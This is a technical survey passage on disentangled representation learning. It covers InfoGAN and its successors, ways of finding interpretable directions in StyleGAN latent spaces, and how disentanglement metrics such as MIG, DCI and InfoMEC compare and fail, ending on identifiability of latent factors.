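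$$I(c;x)=H(c)+\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|x)]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(P(c|x)\,\|\,Q(c|x))\big]$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative, dropping the last term leaves a lower bound:

$$I(c;x)\;\ge\;L_I(G,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{c,z}\big[\log Q(c\,|\,G(z,c))\big]+H(c)$$

This bound is easy to estimate because the program already knows the right answer. It draws a code, generates an image from it, and checks how much probability Q assigns to that code. If V(D, G) is the ordinary GAN objective, the full game is

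$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\;V(D,G)-\lambda L_I(G,Q)$$

Training Q tightens the bound, and training G makes the images contain more information about the code. In most of the experiments, Q shared all its convolutional layers with the discriminator, so it added very little computation.

### Ten categories and ten digits

Chen, Duan and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used a code with one ten-way categorical variable and two continuous values between −1 and 1, alongside 62 noise inputs. Each category had probability 0.1, so the categorical variable's entropy was ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which is the most information it can carry. If Q could narrow each image only to two equally likely categories, the bound would be ln 10 − ln 2, or about 1.61 nats.

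The lower bound on mutual information quickly reached 2.30 nats during training, so Q could identify the category from the image almost perfectly. A plain GAN trained with a Q network, but without rewarding the generator for making the code recoverable, produced images that contained little information about the code.

After Chen, Duan and colleagues matched each category to a digit, the code classified MNIST images with a 5% error rate. This is the evidence that the categories correspond to digits, since ten categories of slant could also reach 2.30 nats. Training used no labels, but the matching required someone to know which digit was which. One continuous value controlled the slant of the digits and the other their width. The generator still produced sensible digits when each value was varied from −2 to 2, a wider range than it received in training.

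### Faces, chairs and house numbers

On the other datasets, Chen, Duan and colleagues judged the results by looking at latent traversals:

- On rendered faces, separate codes changed the horizontal direction of the head, its elevation, the lighting and the width of the face.
- On rendered chairs, codes changed rotation and width.
- On photographs of house numbers, one code changed the lighting and another the digits beside the central one.
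- On CelebA, codes changed head direction, glasses, hairstyle and emotion, although no single face appears in several poses in that dataset.

The pictures of faces and chairs are weaker evidence than they look, because they do not come from a single model that separated every factor. For each factor, Chen, Duan and colleagues showed whichever of five runs most resembled the results of DC-IGN, an earlier method that had used information about the factors. They also used different training settings for different factors. On chairs, for example, the weight λ on the continuous code was 10 for rotation but 0.05 for width.

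InfoGAN did worse than beta-VAE and FactorVAE in later comparisons. On dSprites, it scored about 0.59 under Kim and Mnih's measure, well below FactorVAE's 0.82. That measure tests whether the latent that varies least across a group of images identifies the factor those images share.

### Why a recoverable code can still be mixed

Consider a generator with two binary codes that draws four pictures. Here are two ways it could use them:

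| c₁ | c₂ | Separate codes | Mixed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Red square | Red square |
| 0 | 1 | Red circle | Red circle |
| 1 | 0 | Blue square | Blue circle |
| 1 | 1 | Blue circle | Blue square |

In the third column, c₁ sets the colour and c₂ sets the shape. In the fourth, changing c₁ changes both colour and shape. Both generators produce the four pictures equally often, so the discriminator can't distinguish the generators. Each picture corresponds to exactly one code, so the mutual information is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 nats, in both cases. InfoGAN's objective therefore has the same value for both generators.

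The same problem affects continuous codes. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, point out that even a fully entangled code can have infinite mutual information with the image. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, illustrate the problem with a code for wall colour and floor colour. If the two latents are standard normal, rotating their axes leaves their distribution unchanged, as with Gaussian sources in ICA, but each latent then changes both colours. Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this problem for unsupervised learning.

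InfoGAN's success on MNIST must therefore depend partly on the networks and the training procedure. Lin and colleagues point to the form of Q, which treats the coordinates of the code as independent Gaussians. In their version each has variance 1, which keeps the objective finite. When they allowed Q to model correlations, training became unstable and the disentanglement score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible value for five latents. But this restriction cannot fully explain the separation, because with variance 1 the InfoGAN term amounts to a squared error between the true code and Q's estimate, and rotating a normally distributed code leaves that error unchanged.

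Much of InfoGAN's apparent disadvantage against VAEs came from poor training. Lin and colleagues raised its score from 0.59 to 0.82 without adding a term for disentanglement. They normalised the discriminator's weights, changed the loss and learning rates, and used five continuous codes where Kim and Mnih had used four continuous and one discrete.

### InfoGAN-CR: which code stayed the same?

Lin and colleagues added a contrastive term to InfoGAN's training objective to encourage separation directly. The generator produces two images from codes that share the value of one coordinate, with the other coordinates drawn separately for each image. Another network, H, learns to identify the shared coordinate from the two images. Training rewards the generator when H is correct, so each coordinate should produce changes that are easy to distinguish from those of the others.

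Training can begin with easier pairs, in which every unshared code coordinate differs between the two images by at least 1.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing this restriction later gave clearly better scores on dSprites than keeping it throughout or never using it.

In theory, the contrastive term does not rule out mixed codes. If each image determines its code, a powerful enough H can recover the codes of both images and check which coordinate matches, whether or not the codes are mixed. The term presumably helps because simple, distinct changes are easier for real networks to recognise.

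Lin and colleagues also proposed ModelCentrality, a way to choose among trained models without labels. It assumes that well-disentangled models are more alike than poorly disentangled ones, which fail in different ways. For each pair of models, one generates images and the other encodes them. The method computes Kim and Mnih's score using the generating model's codes in place of the true factors. It averages the scores from both directions and picks the model that best matches the others overall.

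The dSprites results below include Kim and Mnih's score, MIG, and the DCI disentanglement score. The DCI score, from Eastwood and Williams, measures whether each latent helps to predict only one factor.

| Model | Kim and Mnih's score | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, improved training | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| FactorVAE, penalty weight 40 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
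| InfoGAN-CR, chosen by ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| FactorVAE, chosen by ModelCentrality | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The contrastive term improved InfoGAN on all three scores. Without model selection, InfoGAN-CR beat FactorVAE on Kim and Mnih's score but not on the other two. With selection, it led on all three. Comparing a selected model with the average of many runs favours the selected one, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows.

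The InfoGAN-CR results also call for caution because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the model had exactly as many latents as dSprites has factors, whereas FactorVAE had ten. Lin and colleagues first reported a score of 0.90 from 12 runs, then lowered it to 0.88 after 50 runs, because InfoGAN occasionally trained badly and the contrastive term did not fix this. ModelCentrality would also fail if most runs learned the same mixed code. None of the methods Lin and colleagues tried could separate the full range of three-dimensional rotations, or the polar coordinates of shapes in a modified dSprites.

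In small tests, adding the contrastive term to FactorVAE made no visible difference, and adding a total correlation penalty to InfoGAN-CR lowered its score. Lin and colleagues concluded that VAEs and GANs need different methods. This makes sense because a VAE has to learn independent latents, whereas a GAN draws its codes independently from the start.

### HSIC-InfoGAN: removing the extra network

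Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2022), in *HSIC-InfoGAN*, replaced Q with a direct measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of m images, it compares two tables, one of the similarity between every pair of images and one of the similarity between their codes:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(K_xHK_cH)$$

Here K_x and K_c are the two tables, and the matrix H subtracts their averages. HSIC is high when images with similar codes also look similar, so the generator maximises it instead of InfoGAN's bound.

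Liu and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST and judged the results by eye. They found its rotation code better than InfoGAN's and its thickness code about as good, but changing the thickness code sometimes turned a 0 into an 8 or a 3 into a 5. The method saves memory and computation, but it does not prevent mixed codes, because the similarity between two codes depends only on the distance between them, which stays the same when the axes rotate. Removing Q also removes the network that could have encoded images.

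### Local and simple changes

Zhu and colleagues tried to favour changes that people find easy to describe. They assumed that such a change usually affects a limited area of the image, as a fringe affects only the upper part of a face. Their generator therefore learns a mask for each latent, and the latent can alter the image's internal features only inside that mask. Each mask is built from a few soft-edged rectangles.

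They also assumed that changing one latent should have a visually simple effect. During training, the program generates an image, changes one latent and generates a second image. An encoder then estimates the codes of both. Let e_i be the error in the encoder's estimate of latent i for the first image, and e′_i the error for the second. The loss for that latent is

$$\ell_i=\begin{cases}e_i^2+e_i'^2 & \text{for the latent that changed}\\[4pt] \tfrac12\,(e_i+e'_i)^2 & \text{for every other latent}\end{cases}$$

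If one estimate is 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low, the errors add 0.08 to the loss for the latent that changed but cancel for any other latent. The generator therefore reduces the loss most by making the effect of the changed latent easy to recognise.

A test with wall and floor colours supports the assumption about simplicity. Zhu and colleagues rotated the two axes and used an image-recognition network to measure how much the picture changed along them. The total change was smallest when each axis controlled only the wall colour or only the floor colour. Measuring visual change can thus distinguish axes that score the same under a purely statistical objective. It can't settle every case, and Zhu and colleagues concede that no unsupervised model can determine whether people would prefer to describe colour by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness.

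On Shapes3D, the combined method averaged 92.0 out of 100 on Kim and Mnih's score, compared with 83.7 for InfoGAN and a reported 89 for FactorVAE. On dSprites, the mask lowered the score from 83.5 to 81.5, so Zhu and colleagues left it out. A dSprites shape can appear anywhere in the picture, so changing its size or rotation doesn't affect a fixed area. On photographs of faces, image quality did not drop on CelebA but clearly dropped on FFHQ, which has larger images.

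### StyleGAN's intermediate space

Another approach is to take a GAN trained only for image quality and look for factors afterwards. Much of this work uses StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) and which has no loss term for disentanglement. StyleGAN passes its random input z through an eight-layer network to get a second vector, w. It then uses w to control the image by rescaling and shifting the features at every layer of the generator.

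Karras and colleagues argue that the space of w, called W, can be less entangled than the space of z. Suppose the training images include short-haired men and women with hair of any length, but no long-haired men. The distribution of z is fixed and has no gap where long-haired men would be, so the mapping from z to images has to curve to avoid producing them. The distribution of w isn't fixed in advance, so the first network can undo this curvature and separate the factors. Karras and colleagues expect training to encourage this, since realistic images should be easier to generate from separated factors.

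Even if a factor varies along a straight line in W, the direction of that line may combine many of the 512 coordinates rather than follow a single one. Several methods exist to find such directions.

### Finding directions in a trained GAN

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to many sampled values of w. It then moved w along one of these directions at a time, and a person looked at the resulting images and named the change.

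The leading directions often mixed concepts. In a model of faces, the second direction changed both head rotation and gender. Applying it only to the first three layers of the generator gave a purer rotation. Other edits stayed mixed. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that the model learned these links from its training photographs.

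Principal component analysis chooses directions by how much variation they capture, so a single direction can mix several factors. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace edits could be highly entangled and that independent component analysis (ICA) gave better-separated edits. This fits an observation by Härkönen and colleagues that the principal coordinates of W are nearly independent and non-Gaussian, since ICA depends on non-Gaussian sources.

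Closed-form factorisation needs no samples. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, describe how it works. If A is the matrix that the generator first applies to w, moving a distance α in direction n changes the result by αAn. The method looks for the direction of length 1 with the largest effect:

$$n^*=\arg\max_{\|n\|=1}\|An\|^2$$

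The solution is the leading singular vector of A, and the next singular vectors give further directions. Like GANSpace, the method ranks directions by the size of their effect.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained directions in the latent space to be distinguishable. A second network is given an image before and after a move along one direction, and learns to predict which direction was used and how far the move went. A person still has to review the results, which takes about ten minutes for 128 directions.

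The Hessian penalty, which William Peebles and colleagues published in 2020, discourages latents from interacting. It penalises the second derivatives of the generator's output with respect to pairs of different latents, ∂²G/∂z_i∂z_j, which are zero when the effect of changing one latent does not depend on the value of the other. Researchers can use the penalty to train a new GAN, fine-tune an existing one or search for directions in its latent space. The penalty does not favour any set of axes if the output is linear in the latents, because all the second derivatives are then zero however the axes are rotated.

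Results with the Hessian penalty are mixed. Khrulkov and colleagues could not obtain convincing results with their own implementation. Zhu and colleagues compared published results on rendered images of a single object. A GAN trained with the penalty had a somewhat smoother latent space than InfoGAN but produced much worse images, and it spread horizontal and vertical position over three latents.

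### The cost of having no encoder

Someone can edit a generated image along a direction in W, but this doesn't provide the codes for real images that downstream tasks and most disentanglement scores need. Karras and colleagues therefore measured perceptual path length, which is how much an image changes over small steps through the latent space. They report a lower path length for StyleGAN than for a traditional generator. But path length measures how smooth the space is, and a single axis in a smooth space can still change several factors.

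Khrulkov and colleagues afterwards generated 500,000 images, recorded each image's position along ten chosen directions, and trained an encoder to predict these positions from the pixels. This encoder learns only from generated images, so it may fail on real ones that look different. InfoGAN's Q network has the same limitation. Khrulkov and colleagues found that their method worked slightly less well with an older GAN, which they attribute to its less realistic images.

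### Do GANs or VAEs separate factors better?

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021) made the fairest comparison, in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*. They tuned FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and InfoGAN-CR and ran each method 25 times on three datasets. They also tested their own method, DisCo, which jointly learns an encoder and a set of directions in the latent space of a pretrained generative model. DisCo trains the encoder so that moves in the same direction change its output in similar ways, and differently from moves in other directions. An extra loss term pushes each change into a single dimension of that output.

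Each entry in the table gives the average MIG followed by the average DCI disentanglement.

| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.10 / 0.24 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.24 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
| GANSpace on StyleGAN2 | 0.14 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.23 |
| Closed-form factorisation on StyleGAN2 | 0.08 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.32 |
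| DisCo on StyleGAN2 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.22 / 0.29 |
| DisCo on a plain VAE | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.84 | 0.07 / 0.29 |

Neither VAEs nor GANs did better on every dataset. The two specialised VAEs beat InfoGAN-CR on Cars3D and Shapes3D, but InfoGAN-CR had a higher MIG on MPI3D. Its lead over FactorVAE on dSprites under Kim and Mnih's score therefore did not hold across these datasets and measures. Closed-form factorisation, applied to a GAN not trained for disentanglement, did better than both VAEs on MPI3D but worse on Shapes3D.

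DisCo on StyleGAN2 had the highest MIG on all three datasets, but this does not show that GANs are inherently better. In a single-seed test on Shapes3D, removing the term that pushes each change into one latent cut DisCo's MIG from 0.55 to 0.13, while its DCI fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Much of the MIG advantage therefore came from how Ren and colleagues trained the encoder. DisCo's highest DCI on Shapes3D, 0.84, came from applying it to a plain VAE.

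## How is disentanglement measured, and do the measures agree?

Disentanglement scores compare a model's latents with the ground-truth factors behind each image. Some hold a factor fixed, or change it, and record what happens to the latents. Others start from a table relating every factor to every latent, then reduce it to a single number. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) divides these table-based scores by whether the entries come from trained predictors or from mutual information.

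### Scores that fix or change a factor

The beta-VAE score, from Higgins and colleagues, is the accuracy of a classifier. Locatello and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Choose a factor at random and draw two batches of 64 images in which that factor always has the same value while the others vary.
2. Encode the images, pair them across the batches, and take the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair.
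3. Average the 64 differences, which gives one number per latent.
4. Train a linear classifier to name the chosen factor from many such sets of numbers.

A latent that encodes only the chosen factor hardly differs within a pair, so its average difference is close to zero, which identifies the factor.

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to detect factors that a model has failed to encode, which the beta-VAE score can miss. The score uses batches of images that all share the value of one factor. For each batch, it divides each latent's variance by that latent's variance over the whole dataset and picks the latent with the lowest ratio. A classifier then predicts the shared factor from the chosen latent, using whichever factor was most often shared when that latent had the lowest ratio. If the model has not encoded the shared factor, no latent's ratio is distinctly low and the prediction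 is usually wrong.

Both scores can still be perfect when each latent mixes two factors. Suppose the latents u and v are the positions x and y rotated by 30 degrees, so that u = 0.87x + 0.5y and v = 0.87y − 0.5x, where x and y are independent and equally spread. Fixing x makes u vary less than v, and fixing y makes v vary less than u, so the latent that varies less always identifies the fixed factor.

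*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) tested the scores on artificial codes with known faults. A rotated code got 0.96 on the beta-VAE score but 0.34 on the FactorVAE score. Another mixed code got 0.89 on the beta-VAE score and 0.83 on the FactorVAE score. MIG, one of the table scores, was below 0.2 for both codes. A random code got about 0.33 on the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores but 0 on MIG. Guessing among K factors is right one time in K, so a low value on a classifier-based score can mean the model has separated nothing.

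Suter and colleagues proposed the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) in 2019. It fixes one factor, changes the others, and measures the largest resulting shift in the latent assigned to the fixed factor. It then averages this shift over values of the fixed factor, divides by the largest shift possible when nothing is fixed, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means that changing the other factors does not move the latent.

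### Scores that summarise a table

Write f₁ to f_K for the factors and z_j for the latents. The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) uses a table of the mutual information between each factor and each latent. For every factor, it takes the gap between the two most informative latents, z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎, and divides by the factor's entropy H, which is the most that any latent could carry:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(f_k;z_{(1)})-I(f_k;z_{(2)})}{H(f_k)}$$

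SAP, the score that Kumar and colleagues used for DIP-VAE, measures the same kind of gap, but in how well a linear model predicts each factor from each latent alone.

For the DCI scores, Eastwood and Williams train a predictor for each factor that can use all the latents. Most researchers now use gradient-boosted trees, a combination of many small decision trees. The entry R_kj is the importance of latent j to the predictor for factor k. Dividing by the latent's total importance gives shares, $P_{kj}=R_{kj}/\sum_i R_{ij}$, and the disentanglement score is

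$$D=\sum_j\rho_j D_j,\qquad D_j=1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{kj}\log_K P_{kj}$$

where the weight ρ_j is latent j's share of all the importance in the table. D_j is 1 if latent j matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. DCI completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importance across the latents.

Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer introduced Modularity in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018). It also scores each latent separately, but uses mutual information. A latent scores 1 if it is informative about only one factor, and its score falls as its mutual information with other factors grows. Ridgeway and Mozer argued that the definition of disentanglement should not include completeness, partly because forcing each factor into one latent can make a representation less useful.

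### One latent holding two factors

In a hypothetical set of pictures, only colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle) vary, and all four combinations are equally common. The first latent takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, one for each combination, and the second is pure noise.

The first latent determines the colour, so its mutual information with the colour equals the colour's entropy, ln 2. The second latent's mutual information with the colour is zero. The normalised gap is therefore (ln 2 − 0)/ln 2 = 1. The gap is also 1 for shape, so MIG is 1, its maximum.

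For DCI, the first latent is equally important for both factors, so its shares are ½ and ½, and D₁ = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0. The noise latent has no importance and so gets no weight. DCI disentanglement is therefore 0, the worst possible value.

The mutual information gap (MIG) compares latents for one factor at a time, so it does not detect when the same latent is the most informative about two factors. It can also penalise a code whose latents each hold only one factor. If the code stores each factor in two identical latents, the gap between the top two is zero.

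| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One latent for both factors, one for noise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical latents per factor | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the predictor relies on both copies equally.

### How far the scores agree on trained models

Locatello and colleagues computed these scores for thousands of VAEs and compared how they ranked the models. Most of the scores correlated strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets, including Cars3D and SmallNORB. The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement. Modularity was the clear outlier, and IRS also correlated weakly with the rest. The IRS result is surprising because, when the factors are independent, fixing one factor and changing the others should in theory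 test the same property as the other scores. Locatello and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how IRS is calculated.

Agreement across many models does not make the scores interchangeable for any particular one. Two of the models, both trained on Shapes3D, had latent traversals that looked about equally well separated:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
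| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE model's MIG score is twice that of the DIP-VAE-I model, but its DCI score is lower. Locatello and colleagues thought the DIP-VAE-I model might be better disentangled, because one of the FactorVAE model's latents slightly changed the object's shape when it should not have. DIP-VAE-I probably has the lower MIG score because it tends to split a factor across several latents, much like a code that stores every factor twice.

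To find out where such differences arise, Locatello and colleagues applied each summary to the same table. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness then agreed closely, while DCI disentanglement agreed less with them. MIG and SAP therefore measure completeness. These two metrics usually rank trained VAEs much as DCI disentanglement does because those VAEs seldom put several factors cleanly into one latent. More often, the VAEs either match factors to latents one to one or mix all the factors across the latents.

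How researchers fill in the table also matters. A linear classifier can place only one threshold on the first latent in the four-value example. If the values 0 to 3 stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, the classifier predicts colour perfectly but gets shape right only 75% of the time, although the latent has the same mutual information with both. On real models, tables from boosted trees and from mutual information sometimes differed on which factors were most entangled. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI summary, ideally computed from both tables.

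A smaller comparison, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), also found disagreements. Its scores on the beta-VAE metric for Shapes3D ranged from 0.225 to 0.238 across different kinds of VAE, too little to choose between them. But the paper describes the metric as predicting the values of factors, which differs from the definition given by Higgins and colleagues, so the narrow range may come from the implementation.

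### Misassigned factors and hidden combinations

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, identified two flaws in the usual scores. One is that they match each factor to its most informative latent without checking whether that latent is already matched to another factor.

Their example again uses colour and shape. The first latent is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and either value with equal probability for the other two combinations, so it predicts each factor with 75% accuracy. The second latent is noise. If the second latent improves until it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the code is closer to having one latent per factor. But the gap between the two latents for shape narrows, so MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 and SAP from about 0.25 to 0.15.

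Mahon and colleagues say that DCI also falls, but their DCI score averages disentanglement with completeness. The disentanglement score alone correctly rises, from 0 to about 0.24 when mutual information is the measure of importance. So this flaw mainly affects scores that measure completeness.

The other flaw is that a score can miss information carried only by a combination of latents. Suppose one latent is a random bit, and another equals that bit for squares and its opposite for circles. Neither latent alone carries any information about shape, but comparing them gives the shape exactly. Scores that examine one latent at a time miss this, and so do linear predictors. Boosted trees might detect it, so the objection to DCI is weaker.

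Mahon and colleagues first assign factors to latents jointly, so that no two factors share one, choosing the assignment with the highest total mutual information. They then compute two new scores:

- *Single-neuron classification (SNC)* is the accuracy of predicting a factor from its assigned latent alone. If a is the accuracy and r the accuracy expected by chance, the score is (a − r)/(1 − r), or 0 if that is negative.
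- *Neuron knockout (NK)* is the accuracy that a small neural network loses when it has to predict the factor without the assigned latent.

On Shapes3D, beta-VAE scored poorly on both SNC and NK. A network that used all of its latents predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy, but the average SNC was only 19.9 out of 100, and removing the assigned latent lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Together, the low SNC and NK suggest that most of the information was spread over several latents, although a low NK alone could also result from a clean second copy of a factor. Across three datasets combined, SNC and NK also predicted performance on unfamiliar combinations of factors better than the older scores did.

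### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC, a set of three scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness (also called completeness). They wanted to remove two sources of arbitrariness. Researchers usually estimate mutual information by sorting a continuous latent into bins, and the number and placement of the bins can change the result drastically. DCI is very sensitive to the maximum depth of its decision trees, and badly chosen depths can inflate the score.

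InfoMEC estimates mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids bins, and divides it by the factor's entropy to get a table of values N_kj between 0 and 1. After removing latents that barely vary, leaving L of them, it computes modularity as

$$\mathrm{InfoM}=\frac{\frac1L\sum_{j}\frac{\max_k N_{kj}}{\sum_k N_{kj}}-\frac1K}{1-\frac1K}$$

The inner fraction is the share of a latent's information that concerns its main factor. Unlike a gap between the top two entries, this share depends on all the entries. With three factors, for instance, latents with entries (0.6, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same gap, but their shares are 0.75 and 0.6, which rescale to 0.63 and 0.40. InfoC, the compactness score, applies the same calculation to each factor across the latents. InfoE, the explicitness score, measures how much a linear model using all the latents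 reduces the uncertainty about each factor.

If more latents are active than there are factors, modularity and compactness cannot both be perfect, because some factor must be encoded in two latents or some latent must encode several factors. Hsu and colleagues prioritise modularity, and *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* follows them.

The new scores agree only partly with DCI. Across the models that Hsu and colleagues trained, the rank correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. On Falcor3D, a dataset of rendered rooms, beta-VAE and their own autoencoder both scored 0.71 on InfoM, but on DCI disentanglement beta-VAE scored 0.32 and their autoencoder 0.50. The choice between two carefully designed measures of the same property can therefore determine whether a new method appears to be an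 improvement.

Researchers have not settled on one set of disentanglement measures. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) reports all three parts of both InfoMEC and DCI. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) uses MIG, DCI and SAP, and *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) adds a bounded variant of SAP.

### Stress tests from 2026

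In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent criticism of these measures. They constructed codes by formula instead of training encoders, so they knew exactly how each code mixed the factors and could attribute any wrong score to the measure.

Joshi and colleagues concentrated on DCI disentanglement and two scores common in research on identifiability, the question of when data determine the true latents. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs factors with latents one to one and averages the pairs' correlations. R² is the proportion of the factors' variance that a predictor can explain from the whole code. Of the 62 papers they examined on identifiability and related topics, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and only two on DCI.

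Every score failed in some ordinary situation:

- *Correlated factors.* MCC rose as high as 0.97 for a mixed code, because a latent that mixes two similar factors resembles both. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) had already given a mixed code with an MCC of exactly 1.
- *Many latents.* For codes that were linear mixtures of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though the factors were just as mixed.
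- *Few samples.* With only two samples per latent, MCC gave pure noise a score of 0.83.
- *Redundant factors.* In an electrical circuit, current and resistance determine voltage, so a code can omit voltage without losing information. None of the scores recognised this.

R² handled correlation and noise best, but it cannot distinguish a separated code from a linear mixture. Of the four corresponding requirements, MIG partly met the one about noise and failed the other three.

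These failures are less of a concern for the older benchmark results, because the standard image collections have independent factors, most VAEs trained on them have no more than about two latents per factor, and researchers usually compute the scores from thousands of images. In a test with independent factors and two latents per factor, all the main scores still distinguished mixed codes from separated ones. The danger is greater for large pretrained models, which can have thousands of latents but only a few hundred labelled examples. Joshi and colleagues advise reporting a random code's score under the same conditions. Their tests did not include discrete factors, such as shape, or encoders that add noise.

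### The need for known factors

All of these scores require ground-truth factors, and the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores also require sets of images that share a chosen factor while the rest vary. A program that draws the images can easily provide both, but photographs rarely come with records of their factors. Locatello and colleagues found that the scores were fairly stable when computed from 10,000 labelled examples and much less stable with 100.

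Some real datasets do include measurements that can serve as the factors. *GDLAM* (2026), a robotics paper, computes Modularity, MIG and DCI from 5,000 recorded movements, using six measurements of the robot hand's motion and one of its grip. The experimenters still chose which seven quantities to treat as factors.

A model can also supply the labels. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) replaced the true factor labels with labels from a vision-language model, which can describe images in words. The scores changed, but the ranking of the methods stayed almost the same. The reported tests used Shapes3D and a set of animated game characters, where the factors are easy to see and name. Labelling would be harder for a vision-language model where people do not already know the factors, which is also where a method that needs no labels would be most useful.

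## Can unlabelled data determine the true factors?

Unlabelled data alone cannot determine the true factors. For any model with independent continuous latents, infinitely many others mix those latents and still produce the same images with the same probabilities. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2019) proved this, but its theorem leaves open whether real images and real networks have enough structure to favour the right model. The problem is worse when the true factors are correlated, because a model with independent latents can then fit the data perfectly only by mixing the factors.

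### Identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simulated coin as an example of an unidentifiable model. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and we could not work out which pair the program used from any number of tosses.

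In disentanglement, the unknowns are the latents and the decoder that turns them into images. Ambiguity in the order or scale of the latents is harmless, because each latent still holds one factor. The problem is models that produce the same images but mix several factors in one latent.

### Rotating two Gaussian latents

Suppose a decoder g draws a disc from two independent standard normal latents, with z₁ setting its size and z₂ its brightness. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

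$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The joint density of the original latents is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so the new latents are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder can undo the rotation before drawing:

$$\hat g(\hat z_1,\hat z_2)=g\!\left(\frac{\hat z_1-\hat z_2}{\sqrt2},\;\frac{\hat z_1+\hat z_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

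A disc of average brightness whose size is one standard deviation above average has the code (1, 0) in the first model and (0.71, −0.71) in the second. These codes have the same probability density and produce the same picture. The same holds for every other disc, so the two models generate exactly the same distribution of images. But raising ẑ₁ alone makes the disc both larger and brighter, and raising ẑ₂ alone makes it smaller and brighter. The second model is therefore entangled, but the pictures alone cannot rule it out.

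### Uniform latents and the general theorem

The Gaussian distribution is not essential to this argument. If two latents are spread evenly over a square, a plain rotation turns the square into a diamond, which a method can detect. That is why linear independent component analysis (ICA) works for non-Gaussian sources. A nonlinear decoder, however, can undo more than a rotation, which allows a mixture with three steps:

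1. Convert each uniform latent to a standard normal one by replacing its value with the normal value at the same percentile.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees.
3. Convert each result back to a uniform latent, again by matching percentiles.

| Original latents | As normal values | After rotation | New latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.76, 0.24) |
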